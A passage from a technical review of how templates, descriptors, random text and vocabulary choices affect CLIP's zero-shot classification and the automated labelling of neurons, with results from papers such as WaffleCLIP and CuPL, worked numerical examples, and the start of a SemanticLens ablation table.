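| postbox | mailbox 0.47, telephone booth 0.46 |
| celery | green vegetables 0.50, celery 0.47 |
| cymbal | musical instrument 0.55, cymbal 0.46 |

The vehicles labelled "tricycle" come from a collection of driving scenes and look more like rickshaws and carts, so the learned name revealed a labelling error. The names for wall sockets and postboxes changed from British to American English, probably because American English dominates CLIP's training captions. For celery and cymbals, the name of the general category was slightly closer than the exact name.

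This last step closely resembles how Discover-then-Name labels a feature, since both look for the word nearest to a vector. Here the right answers are known, and the nearest word was sometimes too general. The similarities between vectors and words are also modest, and for postboxes the right word and a wrong one differ by only 0.01. In the dataset that most of these classes come from, the learned names of rare classes tended to lie further from the written names. A written name is therefore a less reliable guide to what CLIP associates with an object when the object is rare.

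### Replacing a class with its subclasses

Some names are accurate but too broad to be useful. One class in CIFAR20, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad categories, is "large man-made outdoor things", which covers bridges, roads, castles and skyscrapers. *CHiLS* (Novack, McAuley and colleagues, 2023) replaces such a class with a list of its subclasses. CLIP calculates probabilities for all the subclasses and, separately, for the original broad names. The method then multiplies each subclass's probability by that of its parent class and predicts the parent of the subclass with the highest product.

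Using the true subclasses raised accuracy on CIFAR20 from 59.6% to 85.3%, and average accuracy on the seven datasets with known subclasses from 70.0% to 85.1%. The benefit comes from replacing general names with more specific ones, as results at different levels of ImageNet's class hierarchy show. At the broadest level, CLIP classified 67.4% of images correctly from the general names and 97.1% from the subclasses. Six levels down, where nearly all classes have no further subclasses, the gain was only 2.1 points. CLIP can usually tell that a picture shows a castle, but it is much worse at matching the picture to an abstract description of the category.

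The gain is far smaller when the subclasses are unknown. Novack and colleagues asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, for ten types of each class. Average accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 73.3% with the original names to 74.5% with the GPT-3 lists, and accuracy on CIFAR20 reached 65.0%. Some of the lists were poor, such as "red", "yellow" and "green" as types of apple. When the subclass probabilities were not multiplied by the parent's probability, the GPT-3 lists lowered the average to 71.6%.

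Poor lists reduced accuracy more than long ones did. When Novack and colleagues lengthened four of the true lists with real subclasses that did not occur in the images, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 2.2 points but stayed well above the baseline.

### Descriptions written by a language model

A user can also keep the class name and add a description. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, asked GPT-3 which visual features help to recognise each class in a photo. For a hen, the answers include its beak and feathers. Each answer becomes the descriptor in a sentence of the form "{class name}, which has {descriptor}". A class can have any number of descriptors, and its score is the average similarity between the image and these sentences. The method is in effect a prompt ensemble with a separate set of sentences for each class.

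Menon and Vondrick wanted both higher accuracy and a readable explanation. In one example, CLIP mistakes an airliner for an albatross. Their descriptor method classifies it correctly, and the individual scores show that the aircraft descriptors match the image well while the bird descriptors do not. On ImageNet, the method raised accuracy from 58.5% to 63.0% with the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP.

However, the 4.5-point gain from descriptors was measured against the bare class name. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with "A photo of a {}." in both conditions, and descriptors raised accuracy from 62.0% to 63.1%, a gain of 1.1 points. Most of the original gain was therefore available from a template that contains no information about the class. On a larger CLIP model, Menon and Vondrick's method reached 75.0%, while the standard ensemble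 of 80 templates reached 75.5%.

That last comparison comes from *What does a platypus look like?* (Pratt, Covert and colleagues, 2022), in which GPT-3 wrote whole sentences instead of lists. The method, CuPL, asks GPT-3 questions like the one in the title and samples ten answers to each. For ImageNet, five questions give 50 sentences per class, and CuPL averages their embeddings instead of using the 80 templates. A typical sentence is "A tree frog looks like a small frog with large eyes."

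CuPL reached 76.7% on ImageNet, 1.2 points above the 80 templates. It beat the standard templates on all 15 datasets, by 1.4 points on average and by 6.5 on textures. These gains are better evidence for descriptions than Menon and Vondrick's, because the ImageNet baseline was already a large ensemble and CuPL used fewer sentences. Pratt and colleagues also estimated how much each region of an image contributed to the decision. In a few chosen images, CuPL gave more weight to parts its sentences mention, such as the eyes of a tree frog and the tail of a Schipperke dog, but these examples can't establish that this happens in general.

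### Random words do about as well

Roth and colleagues tested whether the gains came from the content of the descriptors. Their method, WaffleCLIP, keeps the form of Menon and Vondrick's sentences but replaces the descriptors with random text. Half are random words, such as "foot loud", and half are random characters, such as "jmhj, !J#m". Their length is based on the average length of the class names. Each class gets 30 of these sentences, and the score is the average similarity, as before. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets for three versions of CLIP, with the random text results averaged over seven runs.

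| Version of CLIP | "A photo of a {}." | With GPT-3 descriptors | With random text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 52.51 | 54.77 | 54.20 |
| ViT-B/32 | 57.34 | 58.56 | 58.57 |
| ViT-L/14 | 67.34 | 69.14 | 68.95 |

Random text produced between three quarters and all of the gain that descriptors did. On a slightly larger group of 11 datasets, it also scored 56.3%, against 55.6% for an ensemble of 30 hand-written templates.

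Several controls help explain this result. In the first, Roth and colleagues used the highest similarity among a class's descriptors instead of the average. Average accuracy over the 11 datasets fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, slightly below the 55.0% for the template alone. The gain therefore depends on averaging. If descriptors worked by naming a feature visible in the image, the best match should have been a good guide.

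They also tried adding random noise directly to each class embedding, instead of adding text, and averaging the results. This never helped, and larger amounts lowered accuracy. Noise that is equally likely in every direction mostly cancels out in the average, leaving the original embedding. Extra words evidently move the embedding less uniformly, and averaging over many of them gives a better estimate of what the class name contributes.

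A further set of controls used real descriptors but assigned them differently. These figures are for ViT-B/32 over the same eight datasets.

| Text added to the class name | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.34 |
| The class's own descriptors | 58.56 |
| One random selection of descriptors, the same for every class | 58.16 |
| The class's own descriptors with the words shuffled | 57.55 |
| A different random selection for each class | 56.82 |
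| The complete list of another class | 55.03 |

Adding irrelevant text does no harm if every class gets the same text, probably because it shifts all the scores similarly. Text that differs between classes can favour one class over another, and it does the most damage when a class gets another class's full list of descriptors. On ImageNet, swapping the lists lowered accuracy from 63.1% to 59.6%, 2.4 points below the result with no descriptors.

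So the content of descriptors affects CLIP's output, since otherwise another class's list would work as well as the right one. But the effect could come from a few words rather than the whole description, because the lists often contain keywords specific to their class, as Roth and colleagues note.

GPT-3's descriptors changed the plain template's predicted class for more images than random text did, even on datasets where random text was more accurate. Combining the two was also more accurate than using random text alone. For example, adding GPT-3's descriptors to the random ones raised ViT-L/14's average accuracy from 68.95% to 69.53%. Much of the benefit of descriptors comes from averaging over varied text, but their meaning may also make a smaller contribution.

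Roth and colleagues suggest that a language model is better used to supply general context. They had GPT-3 find a category that covers all the classes in a dataset, and wrote "A photo of a {category}: a {class name}." For satellite images, the category "land use" raised accuracy from 40.8% to 48.9%. When they exchanged the categories between datasets, "food" gave 47.8% on satellite images, so most of the gain there seems not to depend on the category's meaning. On bird species, "land use" did slightly better than "bird". The meaning did matter for dishes and pet breeds, where the correct category was the best of the five they tried.

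### Taking the class name away

The class name provides most of the information in these sentences, so it can hide differences in the quality of the descriptors. Several later studies removed the class name for this reason.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors*, first repeated the earlier tests with GPT-4o, a much stronger language model than GPT-3. Average accuracy over 13 datasets was 57.6% for the template alone, 58.8% with random text and 59.1% with descriptors, so even with the stronger model, real descriptors beat random text by only 0.3 percentage points. Lee and colleagues then asked GPT-4o how to tell each class from the classes most similar to it, instead of asking for a general description. Average accuracy with these comparative descriptors was 60.0%.

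Without class names, the general descriptors classified 23.7% of images correctly and the comparative ones 34.7%, a difference of 11 points. With class names, the comparative descriptors were only 0.9 points better.

Gare, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, ran a similar test with Menon and Vondrick's original descriptors on the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. ImageNet accuracy was 55.3% with the class name alone, 59.5% with the name and descriptors, and 15.5% with the descriptors alone. Gare and colleagues attribute the accuracy to the class name. But random guessing among 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so the descriptors also carry information about the images.

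They attribute much of the weakness to how the descriptors were generated, because a language model given only the class name describes the typical case. It describes strawberries as red, but a collection of sketches in their test shows every strawberry as a colourless line drawing. Menon and Vondrick had noticed related problems with GPT-3, which described the taste and smell of jackfruit and described a wasp when given "Vespa", a scooter brand whose name means "wasp" in Italian.

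To test their explanation, Gare and colleagues used labelled ImageNet photographs to choose five descriptors per class from the same pool. Accuracy without the class name rose from 15.5% to 19.4%, and to 23.8% with a larger pool of attributes. It reached 45.5% when they used up to 16 photographs per class and did not limit the number of attributes. The 45.5% is weaker evidence that CLIP recognises each attribute, because *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) found that large sets of attributes perform almost the same as random words. With the class name restored, even 100 selected attributes per class scored only 1.3 points higher than the original descriptors, and Gare and colleagues attribute much of any such gain to averaging.

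Descriptions are most useful when CLIP does not know the name. Menon and Vondrick added pictures of the word game Wordle, which became popular after CLIP's training, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. All the Wordle pictures were among the ten best matches when they searched with descriptions, but none were when they searched with the name, which returned keyboards. They repeated the test with the Ever Given, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021. Searching with descriptions again found all the pictures, while searching with the name found only one, which showed the name written on the ship. These tests covered only two concepts with a handful of images each, but random text could not have produced the results.

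### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly refined the WaffleCLIP result. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure that separates meaningful descriptors from random ones. They removed the class names, represented each image by its similarity to every descriptor in a set, and used those similarities to find its nearest neighbours. They then checked how many of the neighbours were the same in DINOv2, a network trained on images without text. If a set of descriptors captures what the images look like, the two lists of neighbours should overlap.

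On two bird datasets and CIFAR-100, WaffleCLIP's random text gave similar accuracy to real descriptors but much lower overlap. Class names gave the highest overlap. However, a random pool of descriptors shared by all classes gave even lower overlap than the random text, so overlap can't depend on meaning alone.

Results on newer encoders are scarce. *Data Descriptions from Large Language Models with Influence Estimation* (2025) repeated its tests on a CLIP model trained on the public LAION-2B dataset. Its selected descriptions again beat the other methods, which the paper attributes to choosing informative descriptions rather than merely adding text. But its main zero-shot comparison is with plain CLIP and other sources of descriptions, without random text as a control, so it doesn't show how much of the total gain comes from averaging.

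The recent papers confirm that accuracy is a poor test of a descriptor's meaning, but mainly on old models. Most of the tests that use random text or remove the class name ran on OpenAI's CLIP models from 2021. SigLIP 2 still gains 1.5 points from averaging templates, so random text might help it too, but it is unknown whether random text would help as much as good descriptions. Text encoders may also have become better at using long descriptions.

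### Why this matters for labels

A classifier's accuracy depends only on whether it chooses the right class, regardless of whether the class's name, a descriptor or a string of random characters led to that choice. When a program labels a neuron, however, the highest-scoring text becomes the label, and people will read every word of it as a claim about the neuron.

If the candidate phrase "dog, which has floppy ears" gets the highest score for a unit, the word "dog" may have contributed nearly all of that score. There would then be no evidence for the part of the label about ears. Menon and Vondrick found a similar problem with "lion, which has tawny or golden fur". Two of the ten images that matched it best showed Chow Chows, which are dogs with fur of that colour.

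The controls from classification also apply here. A user can score "floppy ears" without the word "dog", or keep "dog" and replace "floppy ears" with random words or with descriptors of other animals. If "dog, which has foot loud" scores as high as "dog, which has floppy ears", the label should be "dog".

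## Why does a change of wording, or of the other words in the list, change the winner?

If a new template raises every candidate's score by 0.05, a unit's label stays the same. It changes only if a rival gains enough on the current winner. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, state the condition for image classification, and it applies equally to units. Let $\Delta$ be the lead of word $w$ over word $v$, and let $\delta_w$ and $\delta_v$ be the amounts by which some change moves their scores. The winner switches from $w$ to $v$ when

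$$\delta_v-\delta_w>\Delta.$$

A new template can change some words' scores more than others because of how the text encoder combines it with each word. Adding words to the vocabulary can also change the scores unequally through the scoring rule, even if none of the added words wins.

### Template part, word part and interaction

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, studied when the embedding of a phrase is a sum of separate vectors, one for each component of the phrase. Applied to a word $w$ in a template $p$, their decomposition is

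$$t_{p,w}=\mu+a_p+b_w+\varepsilon_{p,w}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average embedding over all combinations of template and word. The template part $a_p$ is the average embedding of template $p$ over all words, minus $\mu$. The word part $b_w$ is the average embedding of word $w$ over all templates, minus $\mu$. The interaction $\varepsilon_{p,w}$ is the remainder. Trager and colleagues prove that these averages approximate the embeddings as closely as any sum of separate parts can.

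Now take a vector $x$, which can be the embedding of one image or SemanticLens's average for a unit. The difference between the scores of two words in the same template is

$$x\cdot t_{p,w}-x\cdot t_{p,v}=x\cdot(b_w-b_v)+x\cdot(\varepsilon_{p,w}-\varepsilon_{p,v}).$$

The terms with $\mu$ and $a_p$ cancel because they add the same amount to every candidate. The word parts are the same in every template, so if two templates give different winners, the interaction must cause the difference.

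An invented example shows the sizes that matter. The image is of a boxer dog, and the candidates are "boxer" and "bulldog".

| Template | "boxer" | "bulldog" | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a {}" | 0.224 | 0.236 | "bulldog" |
| "a photo of a {}, a type of pet" | 0.260 | 0.240 | "boxer" |
| Average | 0.242 | 0.238 | "boxer" |

The average of all four scores is 0.240. The second template's scores are on average 0.020 higher than the first's, which doesn't affect the winner. The word parts put "boxer" ahead by 0.004. The second template mentions a pet, which rules out the athlete sense of "boxer", so the interaction adds 0.008 to "boxer" and takes 0.008 from "bulldog" in that template, and does the reverse in the first. This kind of interaction is useful, and Radford and colleagues gave it as their reason for adding such phrases. Other interactions are accidents of the training captions.

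Trager and colleagues also show that, if the image embeddings span the whole space, the template and the word have no interaction if and only if they are independent given the image, under the model's probabilities. The rest of the caption would then add no information about the word once the image is known. Their counterexample is "green house", which means something other than a house that is green.

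Two other conditions are weaker than independence. In the first, the ranking of the words is the same in every context. In the second, only the top word has to be the same. Independence implies the first, which implies the second. A stable label needs only the second, so a label can stay the same despite a good deal of interaction if the winner has a clear lead.

### Small interactions and small margins

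A CLIP-style encoder's embedding of a whole is fairly close to the sum of its embeddings of the parts. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested this on images by pasting objects onto backgrounds. They compared the embedding of each of 300,000 composites with the sum of the embeddings of its two parts. With encoders of the same design and size, the average cosine similarity was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for the image-only DINOv2. They report similar behaviour in the text encoders, which they liken to older models that represent a text as a collection of separate words.

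However, a cosine of 0.91 leaves a lot unexplained. A unit vector with that similarity to the sum of its parts has a component of length $\sqrt{1-0.91^2}=0.41$ at right angles to the sum. Only the part of this component that lies along $x$ affects a score. But the scores of related words can differ by 0.01 or less, so an interaction that makes up a small part of the embedding can still reverse their order.

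Scaling the embeddings to length one can also create an interaction where the encoder's raw output has none. Suppose two raw word vectors have inner products of 2.6 and 2.5 with an image, and lengths of 10 and 9.5. After scaling, the scores are 0.260 and 0.263, and the second word wins. Now suppose a template adds the same vector to both, which raises each inner product by 1.0 and changes the lengths to 11 and 10.9. The scores become 0.327 and 0.321, and the first word wins. The second vector lengthened more because its direction was closer to that of the template's vector.

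### How often should a label flip?

If the interaction behaves like random noise, the chance of a flip follows from its size and the margin. Suppose that the best word leads its only rival by $m$ when averaged over all the templates a user might have chosen. In any one template, the interaction adds to each word's score an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference between two such amounts has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$. For an average over $K$ independent templates, it shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{2/K}$, so the chance that the wrong word wins is

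$$P(\text{flip})=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{K}{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a margin of 0.01 and noise of 0.01, a single template gives $\Phi(-0.71)$, or 24%. Eight independent templates give $\Phi(-2)$, or about 2%.

A user who compares two templates will see more changes than this, because either template can be wrong. Two independent templates disagree in $2\times0.24\times0.76=36\%$ of such cases, while two separate ensembles of eight disagree in about 4%.

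Zaazou and Thomas confirmed on images that when the embeddings of $K$ random backgrounds are averaged, the variance of the remaining noise falls in proportion to $1/K$. They drew their backgrounds independently, but the templates people write resemble each other. Eight sentences that all contain "photo" repeat much of the same interaction. If a word's interactions with any two templates have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is $\sigma^2\bigl(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{K}\bigr)$, and adding templates does not reduce the first term.

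| Correlation between templates | 1 template | 8 templates | 80 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 2% | practically 0 |
| 0.2 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 24% | 17% | 16% |

At a correlation of 0.5, using eighty templates instead of eight helps very little. A few templates of different kinds would help more than many near-copies.

The table assumes a single rival, but a vocabulary of 20,000 words often contains several near-synonyms. With ten rivals, each 0.01 behind the leader, the chance that at least one overtakes it is 68% with one template and 13% with eight independent ones. These figures hold only if the noise is random. In the "boxer" example, averaging would not correct the mistake if none of the templates mentioned animals, because the same error would occur with every template.

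### Subtracting the empty template

The decomposition also explains why subtracting the empty template's score, as SemanticLens does, cannot change which label ranks first for a unit. The embedding of the empty template, $t_\varnothing$, is a rough estimate of $\mu+a_p$, which all the candidates share. The subtraction can still determine whether the unit gets a label. Suppose units A and B have similarities of 0.24 and 0.22 to their best words, and of 0.22 and 0.17 to the empty template. The subtraction leaves 0.02 for A and 0.05 for B. With the threshold of 0.025 that Dreyer and colleagues used in one experiment, only B gets a label. The subtraction can also change which unit best matches a text that a user searches for. If A and B have the same best word, a search for it finds A without the subtraction and B with it.

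Dreyer and colleagues describe the step in prose as subtracting the empty template's embedding, which is not what their formula does. Under that description, the score would be the cosine between the unit's average embedding $\vartheta_k$ and $t_w-t_\varnothing$. The cosine divides by the length of that difference, which varies from word to word.

Subtracting the empty template can change which word wins. Suppose two words have similarities of 0.26 and 0.25 to the unit, and the empty template has a similarity of 0.20. If the words' similarities to the empty template are 0.80 and 0.90, the differences have lengths 0.63 and 0.45. Leaving aside the constant length of $\vartheta_k$, the scores become $0.06/0.63=0.095$ and $0.05/0.45=0.112$, so the second word wins. Dreyer and colleagues say that removing the template's influence makes labels more faithful, but their tests compare labelling with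 and without a template and do not isolate the effect of the subtraction.

The contrastive method of Bouanani and colleagues instead subtracts a multiple of $\phi(x^-)$, the embedding of a contrasting image $x^-$, from the embeddings of the unit's own images. The score of word $w$ therefore falls in proportion to $\phi(x^-)\cdot t_w$, the word's similarity to $x^-$. In their example, a picture of a cat without a carton matches "cat" better than "carton", so the score of "cat" falls more and the label can change.

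### The gap between texts and images

In CLIP's space, texts lie close together in one region, far from the images, even though the contrastive training described earlier might lead one to expect the word "dog" to lie near a picture of a dog and far from unrelated words. In *When Text and Images Don't Mix*, Goodge, Hooi and Ng (2024) put the ten class names of CIFAR-10, such as "airplane" and "cat", into the template "This is a photo of a {}" and compared them with 1,850 names from ImageNet in the same template. The average similarity was around 0.75, although most of the pairs are unrelated. The similarity between the class names and pictures of their own class was around 0.25.

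If many vectors of length one have an average similarity of 0.75 to each other, their shared average has length $\sqrt{0.75}=0.87$, and each vector's difference from that average has length 0.5. Some of the shared part probably comes from the common template. When one image or unit is compared with several words, the shared part adds the same amount to every word's score, so the similarity between the vectors does not by itself make a label wrong. But it helps explain why good and bad candidates have such similar scores, and why the absolute size of the scores means little.

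Crowding does cause errors when scores from different images are compared. Goodge and colleagues used CLIP to detect images that belong to none of a set of known classes. Some images are closer than others to text in general, so unfamiliar images of this kind scored as if they were familiar. A correction based on each image's similarity to the ImageNet names raised the AUROC from 82.6% to 89.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 81.3% to 91.1% on TinyImageNet. A fixed threshold for naming units has the same problem, because units whose images are close to text in general pass it more easily. The empty-template subtraction is a simple way to correct for this.

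It is tempting to close the gap by shifting all the embeddings. Let $g$ be the average image embedding minus the average text embedding. A linear correction of strength $\alpha$ subtracts $\alpha g$ from every image and adds $\alpha g$ to every text. Before any rescaling, the score of class $c$ becomes

$$(x-\alpha g)\cdot(t_c+\alpha g)=x\cdot t_c+\alpha\,x\cdot g-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c-\alpha^2\|g\|^2.$$

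Moving the texts produces the same term, $\alpha\,x\cdot g$, for every class. The term from moving the images, $-\alpha\,g\cdot t_c$, differs between classes and favours those whose text points away from $g$.

Sato and colleagues tested the effect on ten classification datasets. A mild correction helped, fixing 3,487 wrong predictions and spoiling 1,556 correct ones. The correction strength that gave the lowest accuracy spoiled 33,804, and on average 67.2% of a dataset's spoiled predictions went to five classes. (Two of the datasets have only ten classes, so five would attract about half by chance.) They call such classes prediction hubs. Classes with a higher $-g\cdot t_c$ tended to become hubs, and this term had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the number of images assigned to a class. Subtracting it from the scores made predictions less concentrated on every dataset and restored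 part of the lost accuracy on most.

These hubs appeared after a correction that ordinary labelling does not use, so the figures do not measure how common hubs are in plain CLIP. But shifting the image embeddings before naming units could make a few words the labels of many units.

### Words that start with an advantage

A word can have an advantage without any correction. Let $\bar x$ be the average of the unit embeddings $x_k$. The word part's contribution to the score is

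$$x_k\cdot b_w=\bar x\cdot b_w+(x_k-\bar x)\cdot b_w.$$

The first term raises or lowers the score of word $w$ by the same amount for every unit. Unlike the template part, it differs between candidate words, so it can decide the label. The second term depends on what distinguishes the unit.

Frequent words seem to have a slight advantage. Allingham and colleagues compared how often words occur in 400 million web captions with the words' average similarity to ImageNet pictures, and found a correlation of 0.09. That correlation is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in average similarity between words. Subtracting each word's average similarity to random web images changed the correlation to −0.03.

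Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, used a benchmark that pairs each caption with a matching picture and one that differs in the subject, verb or object. Captions with more frequent words scored higher with both pictures, and the difference between the two scores barely changed. Word frequency should therefore matter little when choosing between images for a single text. Labelling, however, compares different texts on the same images, so if a word raises the score for every image, the whole increase counts in its favour.

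In the same tests, more concrete words raised the scores of both pictures, but they raised the wrong picture's score faster. Castro and colleagues conclude that CLIP is more likely to accept an incorrect text if its words are more concrete than those of the correct one. Length had a similar effect, as a wrong six-word caption often scored about as high as a correct three-word caption. A vocabulary that mixes single words with longer phrases may therefore favour the phrases for reasons unrelated to the unit.

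*Grad-ECLIP* (2025) supports the role of concreteness with a different method, which estimates how much each word contributes to a caption's match with the image. Among the 1,000 most frequent words in a collection of captions, more concrete words contributed more, while frequency had no obvious relationship with contribution. This is compatible with the other results because a word's share of a caption's score is not the same as its score when it stands alone. Together, the results suggest that concreteness is a larger concern than frequency. If the effect of concreteness carries over to single words, a unit that responds to celebrations could get the label "balloon" partly because abstract words like "celebration" tend to score lower.

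Of the three main designs, only CLIP-Dissect corrects for such advantages, through its background term.

### Images that suit the template

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Template Bias in CLIP*, measured how many answers change when a template is added to the bare class name. Average accuracy over 11 datasets rose from 62.12% to 64.00%, but 4.93% of the answers went from right to wrong. About 6.8% must therefore have gone from wrong to right, so almost 12% of all answers changed between right and wrong. On EuroSAT's satellite images, 9.8% went from right to wrong and accuracy fell by 4 points.

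Zhang and colleagues also measured how similar each EuroSAT image was to the template without a class name. They sorted the images by this similarity, divided them into groups of 400, and found a correlation of 0.9 between a group's similarity to the template and its accuracy. They see this as a bias caused by the template.

The decomposition casts doubt on the simplest form of that reading, because an image's similarity to the empty template adds the same amount to every class, so some other link must exist. Images that look like typical satellite photographs may be easier for CLIP to classify, or the interactions may cause more errors when the template fits the image poorly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the precise mechanism is unclear. Grouping the images averages out most of the variation between them, so the correlation for single images must be weaker than 0.9. If a similar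 pattern holds for units, labels made with "a photo of a {}" would be least reliable for units whose top images look least like ordinary photographs.

The scores of a set of class texts depend only on the part of the image embedding that lies in the subspace spanned by those texts. In *DEFTS*, Zeng (2026) projected images into this subspace and classified them by the nearest class average, calculated from 80% of the images. He compared bare class names, "a photo of a {class}" and a template written for each dataset on 12 datasets. Better templates steadily raised ordinary zero-shot accuracy but had little effect on the accuracy of the class averages. So the texts span directions that separate the classes whichever template is used, and the template mainly affects how well each text is placed within that subspace.

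This helps little with naming units. ImageNet's 1,000 class texts already span CLIP's entire embedding space, and a vocabulary of 20,000 words normally will too. The subspace then excludes nothing, so the label depends on where each text's embedding lies, which changes with the template.

### How a losing word changes a label

Under SemanticLens's cosine rule, adding a word to the vocabulary can change a unit's label only if that word becomes the new label. In CLIP-Dissect, an added word can also switch the label from one existing word to another, because the softmax divides each image's probability among all the words on the list.

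The effect is easiest to see in WPMI, the simpler version of SoftWPMI in which an image either counts fully or not at all. Suppose a layer has two units, and each has one top image. With $\lambda=0.6$, which is the value Oikarinen and Weng chose for WPMI, the score of word $t$ for unit $k$ is

$$\log p(t\mid x_k)-0.6\,\log\bigl[p(t\mid x_1)+p(t\mid x_2)\bigr].$$

The full formula uses the average of the two probabilities instead of their sum. Using the average would raise every score here by 0.42 and leave the order unchanged.

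Suppose the vocabulary at first contains only the words $u$ and $v$. For unit 1's image, their exponentiated similarities are 4 and 3, so the softmax gives them probabilities of 4/7 and 3/7. For unit 2's image, the exponentiated similarities are 6 and 1. The user then adds a third word, $r$, whose value is 1 for unit 1's image and 93 for unit 2's.

| Vocabulary | Word | Probability for image 1 | Probability for image 2 | Sum | Score for unit 1 |
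|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u$, $v$ | $u$ | 0.571 | 0.857 | 1.429 | −0.77 |
| | $v$ | 0.429 | 0.143 | 0.571 | **−0.51** |
| $u$, $v$, $r$ | $u$ | 0.500 | 0.060 | 0.560 | **−0.35** |
| | $v$ | 0.375 | 0.010 | 0.385 | −0.41 |
| | $r$ | 0.125 | 0.930 | 1.055 | −2.11 |

Adding $r$ changes unit 1's label from $v$ to $u$, although $r$ scores far below every other word for that unit. For image 1, $r$ reduces the probabilities of $u$ and $v$ by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 4 to 3. The label changes because of unit 2. Before $r$ was added, $u$ received a large deduction because it fit unit 2's image very well. Now $r$ takes 93% of that image's probability, which removes most of the deduction.

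In this example, $r$ becomes the label of unit 2, but new words can change a unit's label without becoming the label of any unit. Suppose we replace $r$ with 930 words that each have a value of 1/930 for image 1 and 0.1 for image 2. The totals are the same as before, so $u$ and $v$ have the same scores as in the lower half of the table. For unit 2, $u$ now scores −2.47 and each new word −2.84. Both units therefore have the label $u$, whereas unit 1 had a different label before any words were added.

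This dependence on the other words requires both the softmax and the background term. Extra words would rescale all the old scores for a unit equally if there were no background term, and a word's background score would not depend on the other words if there were no softmax. A rule could therefore penalize words that fit everything without this dependence, for example by subtracting each word's average similarity over the units. Oikarinen and Weng did not include such a rule in their comparison.

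The size of the effect depends on how many words change. Suppose WPMI is run with the settings Oikarinen and Weng used ($a=2$ and the 28 most activating images per unit) on a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Suppose also that a new word is 0.15 more similar than the average word to one unit's images, but no more similar than average to other units' images. Adding it can change the gap between two old words' scores by at most about 0.0003, which would matter only in a near tie. Adding 1,000 such words, for example a long list of bird names when the unit responds to birds, can change the gap by up to 0.28. One odd entry in a large vocabulary therefore rarely changes a label, but adding or removing a whole subject area can change even labels unrelated to that subject.

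### Four scoring rules compared

Plain cosine is the simplest way to avoid this dependence, but it was by far the least accurate of the four rules in Oikarinen and Weng's ResNet-50 test. Rank reorder, another of the four, uses only the order of a word's similarities to the images. It rearranges the unit's activations into that order, so that the image most similar to the word gets the highest activation, and measures how far the result is from the original. The table shows the percentage of units to which each rule gave exactly the right name from the list of ImageNet classes.

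| Rule | Other words affect the score | CIFAR-100 images | ImageNet validation images | Average of four image sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cosine | No | 8.5 | 15.9 | 10.4 |
| Rank reorder | No | 36.3 | 89.8 | 68.4 |
| WPMI | Yes | 23.8 | 87.0 | 61.2 |
| SoftWPMI | Yes | 46.2 | 95.0 | 76.8 |

Rank reorder, like plain cosine, ignores the other words in the list, yet it beats WPMI on average and comes within 8.4 points of SoftWPMI. Ignoring the other words therefore does not explain the large gap between plain cosine and SoftWPMI. With the vocabulary of 20,000 common words, which often lacks the exact class name, Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar in meaning each label was to the true name. SoftWPMI and WPMI both averaged 0.45, rank reorder 0.43 and plain cosine 0.26. The comparison may somewhat favour WPMI, because Oikarinen and Weng chose its settings for the best results on final-layer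 units of a ResNet-50.

Under rank reorder and plain cosine, a template could change the winner even if the text encoder produced no interaction between template and word. A template adds the same amount to every word's score for a given image, but this amount varies from image to image. It cancels in WPMI and SoftWPMI because their softmax compares the words separately for each image. Rank reorder sorts the images for each word, and the template's contribution can change that order. The problem is milder for plain cosine, where the template changes the length of each word's vector of similarities.

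## How much do templates change the names given to neurons?

Only one published experiment seems to directly measure how a template affects neuron labels. In the supplement to SemanticLens, Dreyer and colleagues labelled the same neurons with and without a template and tested how well the labels fit. On average, the template clearly improved SemanticLens's labels and made almost no difference to CLIP-Dissect's. The results do not show how many individual labels changed.

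### The SemanticLens ablation

Dreyer and colleagues ran an ablation, which switches one part of a procedure on or off and leaves the rest unchanged. They labelled the first 200 neurons in the final feature layer of each of five ImageNet classifiers (two ResNets and three networks of the older VGG type). They used three word lists: the 1,000 ImageNet class names, 1,344 labels from Broden, and 531 from PACO, a dataset of objects and their parts, with entries such as "mug handle".

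They ran both methods with three encoders: OpenAI's CLIP, a version trained on the public LAION data, and the smaller Mobile-CLIP. To choose a neuron's top images, they reduced its activation map for each image to a single number, trying both the highest value in the map (max pooling) and the average (mean pooling).

To score the labels, they had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, make 40 pictures of every word on the list. Let $a_k$ be a neuron's average activation on the pictures of word $k$, and let $a_{\text{low}}$ and $a_{\text{high}}$ be the lowest and highest of these averages over all the words on the list. If $k$ is the neuron's label, its score is

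$$\frac{a_k-a_{\text{low}}}{a_{\text{high}}-a_{\text{low}}}.$$

A label scores 0.5 if its pictures activate the neuron at 3, while those of the best word on the list activate it at 5 and those of the worst word at 1. A score of 1 means no other word on the list would have done better, but the list may have no good word for the neuron. Across the five networks and three lists, a random word scored 0.16 on average.

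The table shows the average scores without and with the template, and the change in brackets.

| Method and pooling | OpenAI's CLIP | LAION version | Mobile-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect, max | 0.578 → 0.588 (+0.010) | 0.573 → 0.582 (+0.009) | 0.576 → 0.581 (+0.005) |
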